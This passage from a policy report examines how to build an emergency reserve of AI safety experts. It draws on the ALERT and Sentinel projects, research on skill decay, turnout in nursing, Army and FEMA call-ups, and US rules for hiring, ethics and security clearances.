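The proposal addresses each of these problems. ALERT would have 30 to 50 reservists, each more than 90% likely to switch to emergency work within two days. They would form teams of five to ten, each centred on a field such as AI or biology, and would include managers, lawyers and people who know the media. Kulveit and Leech expected to find reservists among academics, consultants and the self-employed. They also wanted PhD students, who can often change projects quickly if their supervisor agrees.

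A dormant institution would support the reservists. It would already be incorporated, possibly as several charities in different countries, with funds in hand, managers on call and the power to hire. One person would monitor world events and activate a team when a risk passed a stated threshold. Once a year the reservists would spend 7 to 14 days together working on an invented problem, a wargame or a small real emergency. Staff would also keep track of whom the reservists knew, because ministers rarely get advice from people they have no connection to.

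Even the demanding 90% standard provides less certainty than it seems to. If five specialists can't replace each other and each has a 90% chance of coming, all five will come only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). With two people for each specialty, every specialty will be covered 95% of the time. Both figures assume that absences are independent, but they wouldn't be in an emergency that kept all the specialists busy.

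The trigger for activating ALERT was the least developed part of the proposal. Under the proposal, the threshold should be clearly specified and relatively low, but the bar for activation should also be high. By its own account, unexpected events may matter most and would be the hardest to agree on. One reader asked what an ALERT for AI would do, and thought it would end up similar to existing AI policy organizations. Another noted that people in AI policy already assembled quickly, through informal networks of people who trusted each other, when the European Union or the United States announced plans to regulate. This reader thought a larger list of willing people would be the most promising part of the plan.

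### Why ALERT closed

By October 2022 ALERT had seed funding, a board and 50 candidate reservists, and had held 30 interviews and trials to find a director and other staff. The director would work less than half a normal week in quiet times and more than a full one in a crisis. After FTX collapsed, ALERT closed without spending any money. Leech later attributed the closure to the collapse and to an "understandable lack of buy-in" for an organization with very broad responsibilities, a large discretionary fund and no way of predicting when it would prove useful. According to a note on the advertisement for a director, organizations not yet announced would replace ALERT.

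ALERT apparently had little trouble finding volunteers, but it failed because it lacked funding and supporters were unwilling to pay for something that might do nothing visible for years. A narrower reserve, such as one that only reviews AI companies' safety claims, could partly address this by reviewing a published claim every few months. ALERT never held a call-up, so evidence on turnout has to come from medical, military and disaster reserves.

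### Sentinel

In late 2023 the forecaster Nuño Sempere, who had taken part in Epidemic Forecasting, proposed a cheaper version. He and a colleague had foreseen Russia's invasion of Ukraine about two weeks ahead. They made about $19,000 on prediction markets but could not get enough people out of either country. He posted his proposal, *ALERT*, on the funding platform Manifund and asked for a few contributions of $20,000 to $50,000. Joel Becker, one of the backers, offered $5,000 but worried that the project might raise an alarm and nobody would respond.

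The new project, soon renamed Sentinel, never received ALERT's list of volunteers. Instead, ALERT's organizers wrote to the volunteers and directed them to a new sign-up form. Most were lost in the transfer, according to Sentinel's own history. Some may have disliked the new project or missed the message. Still, filling in a form takes only a few minutes, and many more volunteers would probably have dropped out if asked to leave their jobs for three months.

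Sempere rebuilt the reserve to nine people. Its only recorded call-up was partial, when some of the team convened during and after Iranian strikes on Israel. The forecasters had warned of the strikes a week before and again the day before. The team took no action but learned how to convene faster. Sempere wrote on Manifund that he was far more confident that he could detect a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in advance than that he could do anything about it.

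Rai Sur and Nuño Sempere (2025) reported in *Sentinel* that by November 2025 Sentinel had raised about $700,000 of a $1.6 million budget, none of it for emergency response. They called their earlier approach to the reserve team "unnecessarily limiting and not scalable" and wanted to replace it with an alert system that anyone could join and that would record what each volunteer could do. In July 2026, according to its website, Sentinel still had nine people in a "somewhat inactive emergency response team" and was considering hiring someone to lead it.

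The forecasting side has done much better. Its five part-time forecasters cost about $85,000 a year in total, and its newsletter grew from 552 to 3,936 subscribers in a year. In April 2026 they estimated a 14% chance of a cyberattack causing more than $15 billion in damage within a year, according to Sempere (2026) in *Sentinel Global Risks Watch*. Unlike the reservists, the forecasters have work every week and produce results that readers and funders can see. Sentinel is a single organization and chose to put its limited money into forecasting, but its record suggests that part-time experts with regular work are easier to keep than dormant ones.

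### How fast skills fade

The standard work on skill loss, *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* by Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), combined 189 results from 53 articles on people who had learned a skill and then stopped using it. The loss ranged from almost nothing (0.01 standard deviations) right after training to 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year. If scores follow a bell curve, a loss of 1.4 standard deviations puts the average person below about 92% of people who have just finished training.

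The type of task also matters:

| Fades more slowly | Fades faster |
|---|---|
| Physical tasks, such as those that need strength or coordination | Cognitive tasks, such as problem solving and decisions |
| Natural tasks, such as typing or flying on instruments | Artificial tasks, such as mazes |
| Tasks judged by speed | Tasks judged by accuracy |

Reviewing a safety case is a cognitive task judged by accuracy, which puts it among the skills that fade faster in two of the three comparisons. It is also a real job rather than a laboratory exercise, which should slow the loss.

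For experienced people, the figure of 1.4 is probably too pessimistic. Laboratory studies, which usually train people only until they reach a set standard, supplied 88% of the results. Earlier reviews that Arthur and colleagues cite found that practice beyond that point protects a skill more than anything else, and a senior researcher has years of it. The analysis also excluded anyone who rehearsed the skill during the gap, even mentally, whereas a machine learning professor uses much of her skill every day. Research on workplace training has found smaller losses, of 0.24 to 0.84 standard deviations after more than a day without practice, with no consistent link to the length of the gap.

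The evidence on long gaps in practice is also thin. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a much larger analysis with 1,344 results, notes that earlier reviews relied on a modest number of studies, most with short gaps. It covers skills with a physical component, so it can't show how quickly someone loses the ability to spot a flawed argument.

Full-time staff can lose skills too. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention, points to automated systems in which people rarely or never need the manual skill. AI research is becoming automated in this way. If researchers had to work without AI because they could no longer trust it, many might be out of practice at writing and debugging experiments themselves. A planner who keeps a second list of ordinary researchers for that case should have them do some of their work without AI.

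### How fast knowledge of AI goes out of date

A reservist who remembers everything she learned can still be out of date. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in April 2026, did better than Opus 4.6 on most tests, especially in coding, but slightly worse on one test of hacking ability, as Sentinel's forecasters noted. Someone who had learned the older model's strengths and weaknesses could not assume that the new model shared them.

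Knowledge of statistics, experimental design and how organizations hide bad news from themselves stays largely current between model releases. Knowledge of which tasks an agent can do unsupervised, how it tends to fail and which monitoring tools work may last only months. Old habits can even do harm, for example if a reviewer looks for the clumsy errors of last year's agents and misses subtler ones.

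Nobody has measured how quickly this knowledge goes out of date, so the figures here assume that half of what is still current becomes outdated every six months. If a reservist stops working with AI, 71% of her knowledge is still current after three months, 50% after six and 25% after a year. If she catches up completely at a yearly exercise and does nothing in between, 54% is current on average. If she catches up completely every month, the share never falls below 89%.

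Short, frequent practice is probably also better for memory. Cepeda, Pashler and colleagues (2006) say that spreading practice over time often helps a lot, for skills as well as word lists, though some studies found that longer gaps between sessions did not help.

### Ways to keep reservists current

The table below compares five methods at an assumed cost of $800 per expert per day. It excludes the coordinator's salary and the cost of running the models. The retainer is the $2,000 a month that Sur and Sempere budgeted for specialists to advise their forecasters.

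| Method | Days a year | Cost per person | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retainer, with no duties | 0 | $24,000 | May improve turnout but does nothing for skill |
| One day a week of safety work | 46 | $36,800 | Keeps skill and knowledge current, and produces useful work |
| Two-week rotation in a safety team | 10 | $8,000 | Gives practice with real systems and future colleagues, but dates within months |
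| Yearly exercise of two working weeks | 10 | $8,000 | Teaches the reservists to work together, but dates within months |
| Standing model access, with half a day of practice a month | 6 | $4,800 | Keeps knowledge of models current, but gives no practice as a team |

Having reservists work one day a week is the most expensive option but may be the best value, because they do useful safety work in the meantime. It suits consultants and academics with some freedom over their time, but most other people could not manage it alongside a full-time job.

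Paying experts a retainer with no duties is the least effective way to keep them ready. A retainer is worth paying to the few whose employers want compensation for releasing them, and the contract can require monthly practice.

A rotation takes the same time as an exercise, but a reservist who spends two weeks in an AI evaluation team also learns its actual tools and meets the people she would work with. Arthur and colleagues expected skills to last better when people practise under conditions like those in which they will use them. ALERT's founders regretted having no practice as a team, so several reservists should do their rotation at the same time.

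AI can reduce the cost of some exercises. Sentinel has built a wargaming chat program called grim. It uses a language model to generate possible outcomes of each player's action, picks one at random, and then uses the model again to turn the results into a story. *Scaling Wargaming for Global Catastrophic Risks with AI* expresses the hope that this will allow 5 to 100 times as many serious games. Players practice making decisions, but not reading a long safety case. They also learn what they would do first. Sentinel's players often began by making sure that they and their families were safe.

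Standing access with monthly practice is the cheapest option in the table and probably the best starting point. Each month the coordinator could send experts a short task with a known answer, such as finding the planted error in an evaluation report, which they would do using whatever model is current. The scores would show who is still taking part and how ready they are. Public models are enough for most of this, but practice on unreleased ones would need a company's consent.

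Monthly practice and a two-week rotation would together cost about $154,000 a year for a dozen expert reviewers, roughly what Sur and Sempere wanted to pay a head of emergency response. The same program for 50 people would cost $640,000, which is another reason to keep the reserve small.

### The best people are the least available

The most serious objection to any such reserve is that the people it most needs already have demanding jobs. ALERT's founders chose an on-call reserve for this reason, but that only postpones the conflict between job and reserve until members are called up. An AI crisis would also give most AI experts more work in their own jobs, so their employers would want to keep them just when the reserve needed them.

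Sentinel dealt with this by recruiting people without such jobs. Its *Emergency response team* page calls them "capable strays" and contrasts them with a programmer at a company like Google, who earns more money and prestige but is less free to commit. Reservists also had to tell their other projects that Sentinel would come first in an emergency. Both measures should improve turnout, and people between jobs or recently retired may be excellent. But much of an outside reviewer's value depends on being believed, and an independent researcher whom few have heard of will find it harder to persuade a minister or a sceptical professor.

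Sempere also planned to have the most committed reservists speak to their bosses in advance, and to raise money so that they did not bear the full cost of leaving. Employers may agree more readily in a quiet year than during a crisis. They may also break the agreement when a crisis comes, so a written agreement that names a substitute for the absent employee is better than an informal one.

Leech doubted that binding contracts were the right approach. He expected to pay small stipends in quiet times and more in an emergency, and thought that people who had volunteered would come because the work would be the most important in the world. That may be true of some of them. But those already working on AI safety would have an equally strong reason to stay where they are, and moving them would not increase the total number of people working on it.

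A reserve can also ask busy people for less. A professor who gives eight hours a week for six months contributes about 200 hours, enough to examine several safety cases closely, without leaving her job. In Sentinel's wargames, guests sometimes turned out to know people the team could not otherwise have reached at short notice, and making an introduction takes minutes. A well-known sceptic may be most useful by agreeing to read one document within three days and say publicly whether its conclusion holds.

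## What happened when other fields called up reserves?

Usable records exist for four large call-ups in health care, the military and disaster relief. The lowest turnout was in England, where only about 9% of the former nurses who had signed up to help hospitals were known to be working a little over three months later. American disaster workers turned out at a much higher rate, but nearly half of those asked to respond to Hurricane Maria in 2017 refused.

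### Former nurses in England, 2020

The UK's nursing regulator opened a temporary register on 27 March 2020 so that people who had given up nursing could practise again. It began with those who had left in the previous three years and soon added those who had left up to five years before. NHS England's *7-Point Plan Nursing Review Group* (2020) followed their progress up to early July:

| Stage | People |
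|---|---|
| Eligible former nurses, whole UK | 73,000 |
| Joined the temporary register, whole UK | 14,251 |
| Joined the temporary register, England | 11,834 |
| Passed their checks, and an employer received their details | 3,490 |
| Employed | 1,007 |

Four out of five eligible people never joined. In England, about 70% of those who joined never had their details passed to an employer, and about 70% of the rest were not employed. That leaves about 9% of joiners employed through the national process. The real turnout was probably higher, because some returners approached hospitals themselves and the review could not establish how many of them found work.

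Much of the delay came from checks that began only after people had volunteered. On average, 26.5 days passed between the contractor Capita receiving a volunteer's survey and an employer receiving her details. At that pace, a nurse who joined and completed the survey on the first day would have had her details reach a hospital around 22 April. The survey also collected too little information about skills, so nobody could identify the critical care nurses and send them first, and local teams had to interview people again.

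National officials thought hospitals used few returners because demand had changed. Hospital and community leaders disagreed and said they would have employed more returners if they had known more about them. Employers in London received 7% of the nurses' details but accounted for 11% of the nurses employed. Demand was highest in London, so this fits the officials' explanation, but it doesn't rule out the leaders' explanation.

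Official announcements made the call-up look much more successful. MDDUS's *Significant response in plea to retired NHS staff* (2020) reported on 14 April that nearly 5,000 former staff of all professions were back on the front line and another 10,300 had passed their checks. *Readying the NHS and adult social care in England for COVID-19*, by the UK's public spending auditor, the NAO, counted around 8,000 retired or former staff "making themselves available". But a minister's written answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department of Health and Social Care*, put the number employed by July at 2,140. Different definitions probably explain most of the gap. NHS England's data listed nurses as "deployed" once an employer had received their details, and as "employed" only if they had worked.

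Most of the extra nurses on Covid wards were already on the staff. Eleven directors of nursing told the review that they had moved up to a quarter of their nurses, and that this supplied over 75% of the increase. They could do this because hospitals had stopped planned operations and fewer patients were coming in for urgent care. But staff were also falling ill, and according to The Independent's *Bid to boost nurse staffing in hospitals ahead of coronavirus failed*, hospitals ended up with a net loss equal to 3,694 full-time nurses, more than three times the number of returners.

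### The US Army's recall of former soldiers

US Army enlistment contracts last eight years, and a soldier who leaves active or reserve duty earlier spends the rest of that time in the Individual Ready Reserve. In 2004, during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the Army decided to call up almost 5,700 of the roughly 114,000 people in it. The Army needed only 4,402 but expected that about 23% of those it called up wouldn't end up serving.

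HeraldNet's *Half of Ready Reservists seek delays, exemptions* (2005) gives the position in late February 2005:

- The Army had approved 3,802 orders to report for duty.
- 1,992 soldiers had asked for a delay or an exemption. About 40% of the requests were for medical reasons and about 25% for family care, while others cited college or money.
- The Army had granted 1,539 of these requests and refused 89, with 364 undecided.
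- 357 soldiers had not reported for duty. The Army was still trying to contact them and had not charged any of them with being absent without leave.

This snapshot doesn't show the final turnout, because some of those who got a delay will have reported later. If all these soldiers were among the 3,802, about half had an approved request or had failed to appear. The Army granted about 95% of the requests it decided. Its legal power got nearly everyone to respond, but did much less to make people serve when they had a good reason not to.

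Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), had foreseen some of the difficulty. In 2003 GAO found that the armed forces lacked the information to make full use of the 300,000 trained people in their Individual Ready Reserves. An earlier GAO report found that nobody had assessed these people's skills, and that training went mainly to those who volunteered for it rather than those who needed it most. The Army dealt with this in 2004 by promising to train everyone before sending them into combat. The training took time, but the Army already knew how to teach many of the jobs, such as driving trucks and repairing vehicles.

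### FEMA's on-call workers in 2017

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) coordinates the US government's response to disasters. Its reservists are on-call employees with two-year appointments who must be able to leave on 24 hours' notice. FEMA may dismiss anyone who declines three deployments in a year without good cause. GAO's *FEMA Disaster Workforce* reports that FEMA had 6,793 reservists at the end of the 2017 fiscal year, 15% below its target.

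Three major hurricanes and two groups of wildfires followed one another between August and December 2017. For each, GAO calculated the share of staff who declined when FEMA asked them to go, although its own records showed them as available:

| Disaster in 2017 | Declined |
|---|---|
| Hurricane Harvey | 30% |
| Hurricane Irma | 43% |
| Hurricane Maria | 48% |
| October wildfires in California | 42% |
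| December wildfires in California | 18% |

These percentages cover all FEMA staff, including permanent employees with other duties. The season's peak gives a rough turnout figure for reservists alone. FEMA then had 14,684 people in the field, and about 32% of them were reservists. That makes about 4,700 reservists, or 69% of those on its list. The figure doesn't show how many arrived within a day, but it is far higher than the turnout among English nurses.

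The refusals were worst at Maria partly because people were tired from Harvey and Irma and conditions in Puerto Rico were hard. By the time Maria struck, 18 of FEMA's 23 specialist groups also had 25% or less of their staff left to deploy. If 48% of those remaining refused, a group with 25% left could send only 13% of its staff. An AI reserve would face the same problem if one incident closely followed another.

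Some reservists refused because they could lose their regular jobs by going. Reuters reported in 2018, in a story carried by Lincoln Daily News, that most FEMA reservists were retired people or recent graduates because others, unlike military reservists, could not count on getting their jobs back. Congress extended this protection to FEMA's reservists in 2022, through the Civilian Reservist Emergency Workforce Act. The 2017 figures predate the law. It should allow a wider range of people to join, but it won't reduce reservists' fatigue or permanent employees' other duties.

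### Qualified on paper

FEMA had a formal system for recording who could do which job. Staff completed a book of tasks, an evaluator signed off each one, and managers reviewed the result. The system still did not reliably measure readiness. In all 14 of GAO's focus groups on the subject, participants had met officially qualified colleagues who could not do their jobs. In 10 of the groups, participants also described colleagues who could do the work but lacked the qualification.

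At one field office, managers counted 20 qualified people who could not perform basic tasks, such as opening the program's information system. Managers of another team there said about half of their qualified staff were not proficient. A third group of managers said covering for such colleagues could extend a 12-hour day to 14 hours.

Part of the problem was that people had reasons to certify each other as qualified. Reservists earned more once they qualified, and managers had targets for the share of staff who were qualified. One evaluator admitted signing off tasks for a woman he did not think could do them. FEMA later sent her to a smaller disaster as the only person responsible for her area, and she could not do the job.

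An AI reserve would create the same incentives if it paid members more for passing a test, or if its funder counted how many passed. Results from the monthly exercises with a planted error, described earlier, are harder to inflate, as long as the person who sets the exercises doesn't also have to report a high pass rate.

### Borrowing staff from other agencies

FEMA's parent department, Homeland Security, also runs a Surge Capacity Force of federal employees who volunteer to leave their usual jobs temporarily and help in a disaster. They normally serve for up to 45 days, and for three months at most. In 2017 the department sent 2,740 volunteers from eight of its own branches. For the first time it also asked the rest of the government for volunteers, and 34 departments and agencies supplied 1,323 more. The total of 4,063 made the force the second-largest group in the field at the season's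 peak.

GAO doesn't report how many people were asked or how many refused, so this total doesn't give a turnout rate. It does show that a government can move thousands of employees it has already vetted without waiting for new appointments, though their home agencies had to manage without them.

FEMA also hired 4,095 local people between August and November 2017, slightly more than it borrowed through the Surge Capacity Force. Hiring over about four months can suit the long recovery after a hurricane, but it is too slow for a decision due in the first week. According to VICE News' *FEMA is facing hurricane season with a vastly depleted workforce*, background checks on new FEMA reservists could take from two weeks to a year.

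### Compulsory recall in the UK

The UK now plans to rely more on compulsion. About 95,000 former service personnel are liable for recall, according to Malay Mail's *Britain expands reserve pool* (2026). For those who were not officers, this liability ends at age 55 or, if sooner, 18 years after leaving the army or air force or six years after leaving the navy or marines. The Armed Forces Bill would raise the age limit to 65 and set the period at 18 years for everyone.

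The bill would also allow earlier recall. The government can currently recall people only in a national danger, a great emergency or an attack on the UK. The bill adds warlike operations, including those still in preparation. One reason, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Armed Forces Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026), is that former personnel now need so much retraining that waiting until war has almost begun is too risky. The same applies to AI experts. The longer they take to become useful, the earlier someone has to call them up, and the more often the call will be a false alarm.

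The new rules will apply to people now serving in the regular forces or volunteer reserves unless they opt out, which they will have at least six months to do. People who have already left will come under the rules only if they opt in. Anyone recalled can still apply for an exemption or for financial help. UK Parliament's *Armed Forces Bill* (2026) shows that the bill was still passing between the two Houses on 1 December, and the government expects the changes to take effect in spring 2027. *Sticking Power or Plaster?*, from the defence think tank RUSI, describes the bill as a useful technical improvement but no substitute for proper funding of the reserves.

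The main difference between compulsory liability and volunteering is that a person liable for recall has to apply to be excused and give a reason, while a volunteer can refuse by ignoring an email. Compulsory liability also produces a much longer list to choose from. The US Army needed only about 4% of its list and could concentrate on the trades it was short of. But because of exemptions, whether any one person will serve is nearly as uncertain as with a volunteer, so a legal duty is of little help to planners who need a particular expert.

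No government has this kind of power over machine learning professors, but an organization could copy the defaults without imposing a legal duty. A public institute that tests AI models could tell departing staff that their names will stay on an emergency list for three years unless they object. This would probably keep more people on the list than inviting them to join, though the extra people would be less committed.

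### The four call-ups compared

| | English nurses | Army recall | FEMA reservists | Surge Capacity Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty to serve | None | Yes, under an eight-year contract | No, but refusing three times in a year could cost them the post | None |
| Training in peacetime | None through the reserve | Little, and mainly for volunteers | Courses and supervised tasks, with unreliable sign-off | Probably little, since their usual work was elsewhere |
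| Employer protection | Mattered little to those who had retired | A right to return to their jobs | None in 2017, but the same right since 2022 | They remained federal employees |
| Checks done beforehand | No | Service records, with gaps | Yes | Yes, as federal employees |
| Someone ready to receive them | Often not | Yes, with training before combat | Yes, but supervisors had to reassess their skills | Yes, in FEMA's field offices |
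| Turnout | About 9% | Unclear, but about half asked for a delay or exemption | About 69% at the peak | Unknown |

A legal duty doesn't seem to explain the differences, since FEMA's reservists had none and still came in large numbers. They were already employees, had passed their checks and had a field office to report to, none of which was true of the nurses. Four cases can't establish a rule, especially since the FEMA figure comes from a list of people who had already accepted a job, while the nurses on the register had made no commitment.

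The earlier break-even calculation assumed that 60% of 50 outside reservists would turn out and that 80% of those would be able to do the job. If turnout is instead 69%, as at FEMA, and only half of those who come can do the job, the reserve breaks even when an hour in the critical period is worth about 0.4 times an hour now, close to the original 0.3. With the nurses' turnout of 9% and the original 80% readiness, the threshold rises to about 2.1 after one year of upkeep and above 6 after three. A list that takes little upkeep is therefore worth having only if its organizers do enough beforehand to avoid a turnout as low as the nurses'.

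### Why some volunteers worked and others waited

Comparisons within the English call-up are more informative because they involve the same country and emergency. Some applicants to NHS Professionals, an agency that supplies temporary staff to hospitals, had a hospital that already knew and wanted them, often because they had worked there before. Others had no such connection.

The first group had 7,153 people who were ready to work, and the agency booked 134,458 shifts for them, about 19 each. The second group included 3,001 people who were ready to work but unknown to any hospital, and they got 18,196 shifts, about six each. But the first group included many healthcare assistants, and people who stay in touch with a former employer may be keener to return. Even so, a threefold difference is large, and NHS England also found that people with a previous link were more likely to be used.

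An existing institution can also provide that link. Of the nursing students who volunteered and whose universities put them forward, 94% had been matched with an employer and 76% had started by early July, most of them after the peak. The government department that runs welfare benefits invited 1,009 of the nurses it employs to help, and 829 (82%) filled in a survey. Only about 20% of eligible former nurses joined the temporary register. The comparison suggests that people are easier to reach through an organization they already belong to, although filling in a survey is a much smaller commitment than returning to a ward.

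Some volunteers dropped out because nobody told them what was happening. NHS England found that people on the register had heard little, even when long delays became obvious. It feared that their willingness to help in a second wave was fading, and could not find out whose job it was to keep in touch with them.

Others reached a ward and then left, some because they felt overwhelmed. Their colleagues often didn't know they were returners and expected them to take a normal number of patients straight away. A reservist reviewing an AI company's safety case could be overwhelmed in the same way if the regular team, already behind, gave her a full share of the documents on her first morning.

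All this suggests that an AI reserve should assign each reservist to a team before any emergency. The team leader should meet her, know what she can do and plan her first week. The coordinator should finish as many checks as possible in advance and, if a call-up stalls, tell people why.

### Where AI experts differ

The most obvious difference is size. A planner with thousands of names can allow for a turnout of 50% by calling twice as many people as needed, as the US Army partly did. With a dozen experts, chance matters much more. Suppose the reserve has two people in each of six specialties, and each person has a 52% chance of coming, the acceptance rate for Hurricane Maria. Each specialty then has a 77% chance of being covered (1 − 0.48²), but the chance of covering all six is only about 21% (0.77⁶). At the nurses' turnout of 9%, the chance that nobody comes is about one in three.

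AI experts' employers would also want them at the same time as the reserve did, and AI companies would be competing to hire outside experts. By contrast, many former nurses were retired, and an army truck driver's civilian employer was rarely involved in the war. The closest parallel is FEMA's permanent staff, some of whom could not deploy because of their regular duties. A right to return to the old job removes one reason to refuse, but it would matter little to a well-paid researcher who could easily find another job and is worried about abandoning an urgent project.

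Reviewing AI is also harder to standardize. NHS Professionals recruited and checked 9,238 people for the national contact-tracing program and placed 8,652 of them, or 94%. It placed 68% of its hospital workers with an existing link. Contact tracing follows a script, so one trained person can easily replace another, whereas a ward needs someone with the right skills on the right shift. Judging a safety case is even less scripted than ward work. FEMA could not reliably certify people for jobs that it had defined in detail, and nobody has yet written an equivalent list of tasks for reviewing AI.

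In other respects AI experts should be easier to mobilize. A coordinator can know twelve people personally and phone them all in a morning, which was impossible with 11,834 nurses. Reviewers don't have to stay in a hurricane zone or risk infection on a ward. Many could also start work from home within hours, if the company or government they are helping lets them see the evidence remotely.

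## How can outside AI experts get into government quickly?

An outside expert can start work within hours only if officials can legally show her the evidence. Suppose a US agency suspects on a Monday that an AI model is behind a spreading cyberattack, and wants a particular researcher to join its team within a week. She works on model security at a for-profit AI company, holds company stock and has never served in government. The agency has to appoint her or sign a contract with her, check her financial interests, and clear her to see classified information. If it starts that Monday, the clearance alone will probably take months.

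The fullest study of these steps is *Building AI Surge Capacity*, published in November 2025 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. It found that most of the experts the US government would need in an AI emergency work outside government, and that the existing routes for bringing them in are too slow. Three of these routes bypass the normal competition for federal jobs.

### Three ways to appoint her

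The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) lets agencies borrow people from universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres. It excludes independent researchers and employees of for-profit companies, even public benefit corporations such as Anthropic. Someone at a nonprofit evaluator such as METR could qualify after 90 days in the job, but an IPA assignment typically takes three to six months to arrange, and sometimes a year.

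Paperwork takes up much of that time. According to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, an organization seeking certification must supply its articles of incorporation, its bylaws and a tax-authority statement that it is a nonprofit. The Interior Department's *Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) Mobility Program* also requires a written agreement signed by the assignee, the lender and the department. The lender and the department can divide the cost however they like, so a university could keep paying a professor's whole salary. Guidance from OPM, the government's personnel office, also allows intermittent assignments, in which a person is formally assigned to the agency but works only when called.

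Agencies can appoint anyone as an expert or consultant, whoever their employer is. But regulations forbid agencies from using these appointments for work that regular employees do or to cover staff shortages, which is a problem for an agency that has three AI specialists and needs ten. Agency reviewers must check each appointment against this rule, and in an emergency they may have many to check at once. An expert can waive government pay and keep an outside salary. The limit on government pay for experts was about $163,000 a year in 2025. An expert who works only when called can keep the appointment indefinitely.

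Schedule A is a collection of exceptions to normal hiring rules. One of them covers any "critical hiring need", and an agency can use it to hire someone from a company for work that the agency's own staff also do. Another lets university faculty serve up to 130 working days a year. Schedule A hiring usually takes weeks or months, but it has the fewest required steps, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy thought an agency might complete it within days or a couple of weeks in a crisis. The agency has to pay the full government salary, because Schedule A has no provision for sharing costs or for unpaid service. The Office of Personnel Management can add new exceptions without asking Congress, so it could add one for AI emergencies.

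| Route | Whom it can reach | Usual time | Who pays | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPA | Staff of universities, nonprofits and federal research centres | 3–6 months, sometimes a year | Negotiable | No one from a for-profit company |
| Expert or consultant | Anyone | Could be short, but internal reviews slow it | The agency, unless the expert waives pay | No work that regular employees do |
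| Schedule A, critical need | Anyone | Weeks or months, perhaps days in a crisis | The agency | 30 days, with one extension of 30 |

For this researcher, the critical-need exception offers the best chance of starting by the following Monday. But the appointment would end after two months, long enough for the first response to a cyberattack but not for a critical period that lasts a year. The agency could use that time to arrange an expert appointment for her.

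### Special government employees

Whichever hiring route it uses, the agency should also consider making her a special government employee. This legal status is separate from the hiring route and partly relaxes the ethics rules for people who serve the federal government for at most 130 days in a year. The agency decides on it before she starts, based on a good-faith estimate that she will stay within the limit. If the emergency unexpectedly keeps her past the limit, she retains the status for the rest of that year.

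A limit of 130 days is 26 five-day weeks. If an expert spends ten days a year on exercises, 24 weeks remain for emergencies, which is enough for most incidents.

The status mainly helps with pay. Section 209 of the federal criminal code bars most federal employees from accepting outside pay for their government work. Special government employees are exempt, so her company can continue her salary while she serves. Two other criminal laws still apply to her and are harder to satisfy.

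### Her company stock

Section 208 bars federal employees from taking a substantial part in any particular matter that would directly and predictably affect their own financial interests or those of an outside employer. If the model behind the cyberattack is her company's, she may know it better than anyone in government, but she is also the person the law is most likely to exclude. A rival's model could raise the same problem, since an order to shut it down might benefit her company.

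An expert who sells her stock still has a conflict of interest if she has a job to return to, and few people would sell their stock to serve for three weeks. An agency can sometimes grant her a waiver, or keep her away from particular documents and decisions. Either way, ethics lawyers need to know her holdings and her task in some detail, and in a new emergency the task may change every day.

After she leaves, Section 207 permanently bars her from representing anyone before the government on a specific matter she worked on substantially as an official. MIT's lawyers have interpreted this cautiously and told staff they could not work on the same matter after returning to the university. An AI researcher who expects to spend years on the security of one family of models might refuse a three-week call-up for that reason.

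### The 2026 opinion on unvested stock

Technology companies often pay staff partly in restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that "vest", or are handed over, in instalments as long as the employee stays with the company. OPM wanted to recruit employees who would take unpaid leave from these companies to join the US Tech Force, a program of one- to two-year government jobs. It asked the Justice Department whether shares that vested during the leave would count as illegal outside pay under section 209.

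The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209 to Continued Receipt* (2026) concludes that stock that keeps vesting during government service generally would not violate the law. A violation requires "an intentional, direct link" between the payment and the government work. In its example, a company awards an employee stock in December 2024, before anyone has discussed government service, and the stock vests quarterly over three years. The employee joins an agency in January 2026 for 12 months. The company had fixed the amounts and dates in advance, and the shares would vest in the same way if he were on parental leave. Four of the 12 instalments fall within his year of service, so if he had to forfeit them, he would lose $200,000 of a $600,000 grant.

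OPM's director, Kupor (2026), in *Pounding the Rock at OPM*, called the opinion modest but powerful, because it binds the executive branch and because agencies can rely on it for other exchange programs. Its conclusion depends on several assumptions, though, and some of them fit AI companies badly:

- The company is large, publicly traded and diversified. The opinion expressly leaves out start-ups, which may use stock as a substitute for salary, and the complicated pay packages of top executives.
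- The employee is fairly junior and does not make policy. A senior researcher advising on whether to shut down a model would be in a different position.
- The company makes no special awards. New stock granted during government service could be illegal, and so could a discretionary grant made close to the time when the company nominates someone. The Office of Legal Counsel advised that nominations should come only after any discretionary grants.
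- People on leave for government service get no better benefits than people on comparable leave. If only the first group kept their health insurance, for example, that might be a problem.

The opinion's largest assumption is that the employee will stay out of any matter affecting her company. OPM told the lawyers to assume this, so the opinion does not settle how someone who works on AI in government can avoid matters that affect an AI company.

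The opinion changes little for short call-ups. A special government employee was already exempt from section 209, so her stock could vest while she served. The opinion matters more for people who will serve more than 130 days a year, but section 208 remains the main obstacle for them.

### The security clearance

The agency may have classified intelligence about who is behind the cyberattack. To see it, the researcher would need a Secret or Top Secret clearance. Some material also requires a further approval for access to "sensitive compartmented information". A Secret clearance usually takes several months. Top Secret with compartmented access takes at least six months and often a year or more.

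Some official figures can make the process look much faster because they cover only part of it. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) shows that the investigation, one of three stages, took 60 days for high-risk cases, which include Top Secret, down from a peak of 157. According to ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site, a contractor's employee waited 243 days for a Top Secret clearance, including 126 days for adjudication, in which officials read the investigators' findings and decide whether to grant the clearance.

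| What the figure covers | Secret, or moderate risk | Top Secret, or high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation only, third quarter of fiscal 2026 | 40 days | 60 days |
| Whole process, government-wide | 109 days | 220 days |
| Whole process, contractors' staff, first quarter of fiscal 2026 | 156 days | 227 days |

The government-wide figures come from ClearanceJobs' *Customer Experience Takes Central Stage in Security Clearance Reform* (2026) and the contractor figures from ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026). The contractor figures are probably the better guide for someone from an AI company, because military recruits make up a very large part of the government-wide data and pull its averages away from what contractors experience (ClearanceJobs, *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process*, 2026). But the contractor figures are also optimistic,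 since they leave out the slowest 10% of cases.

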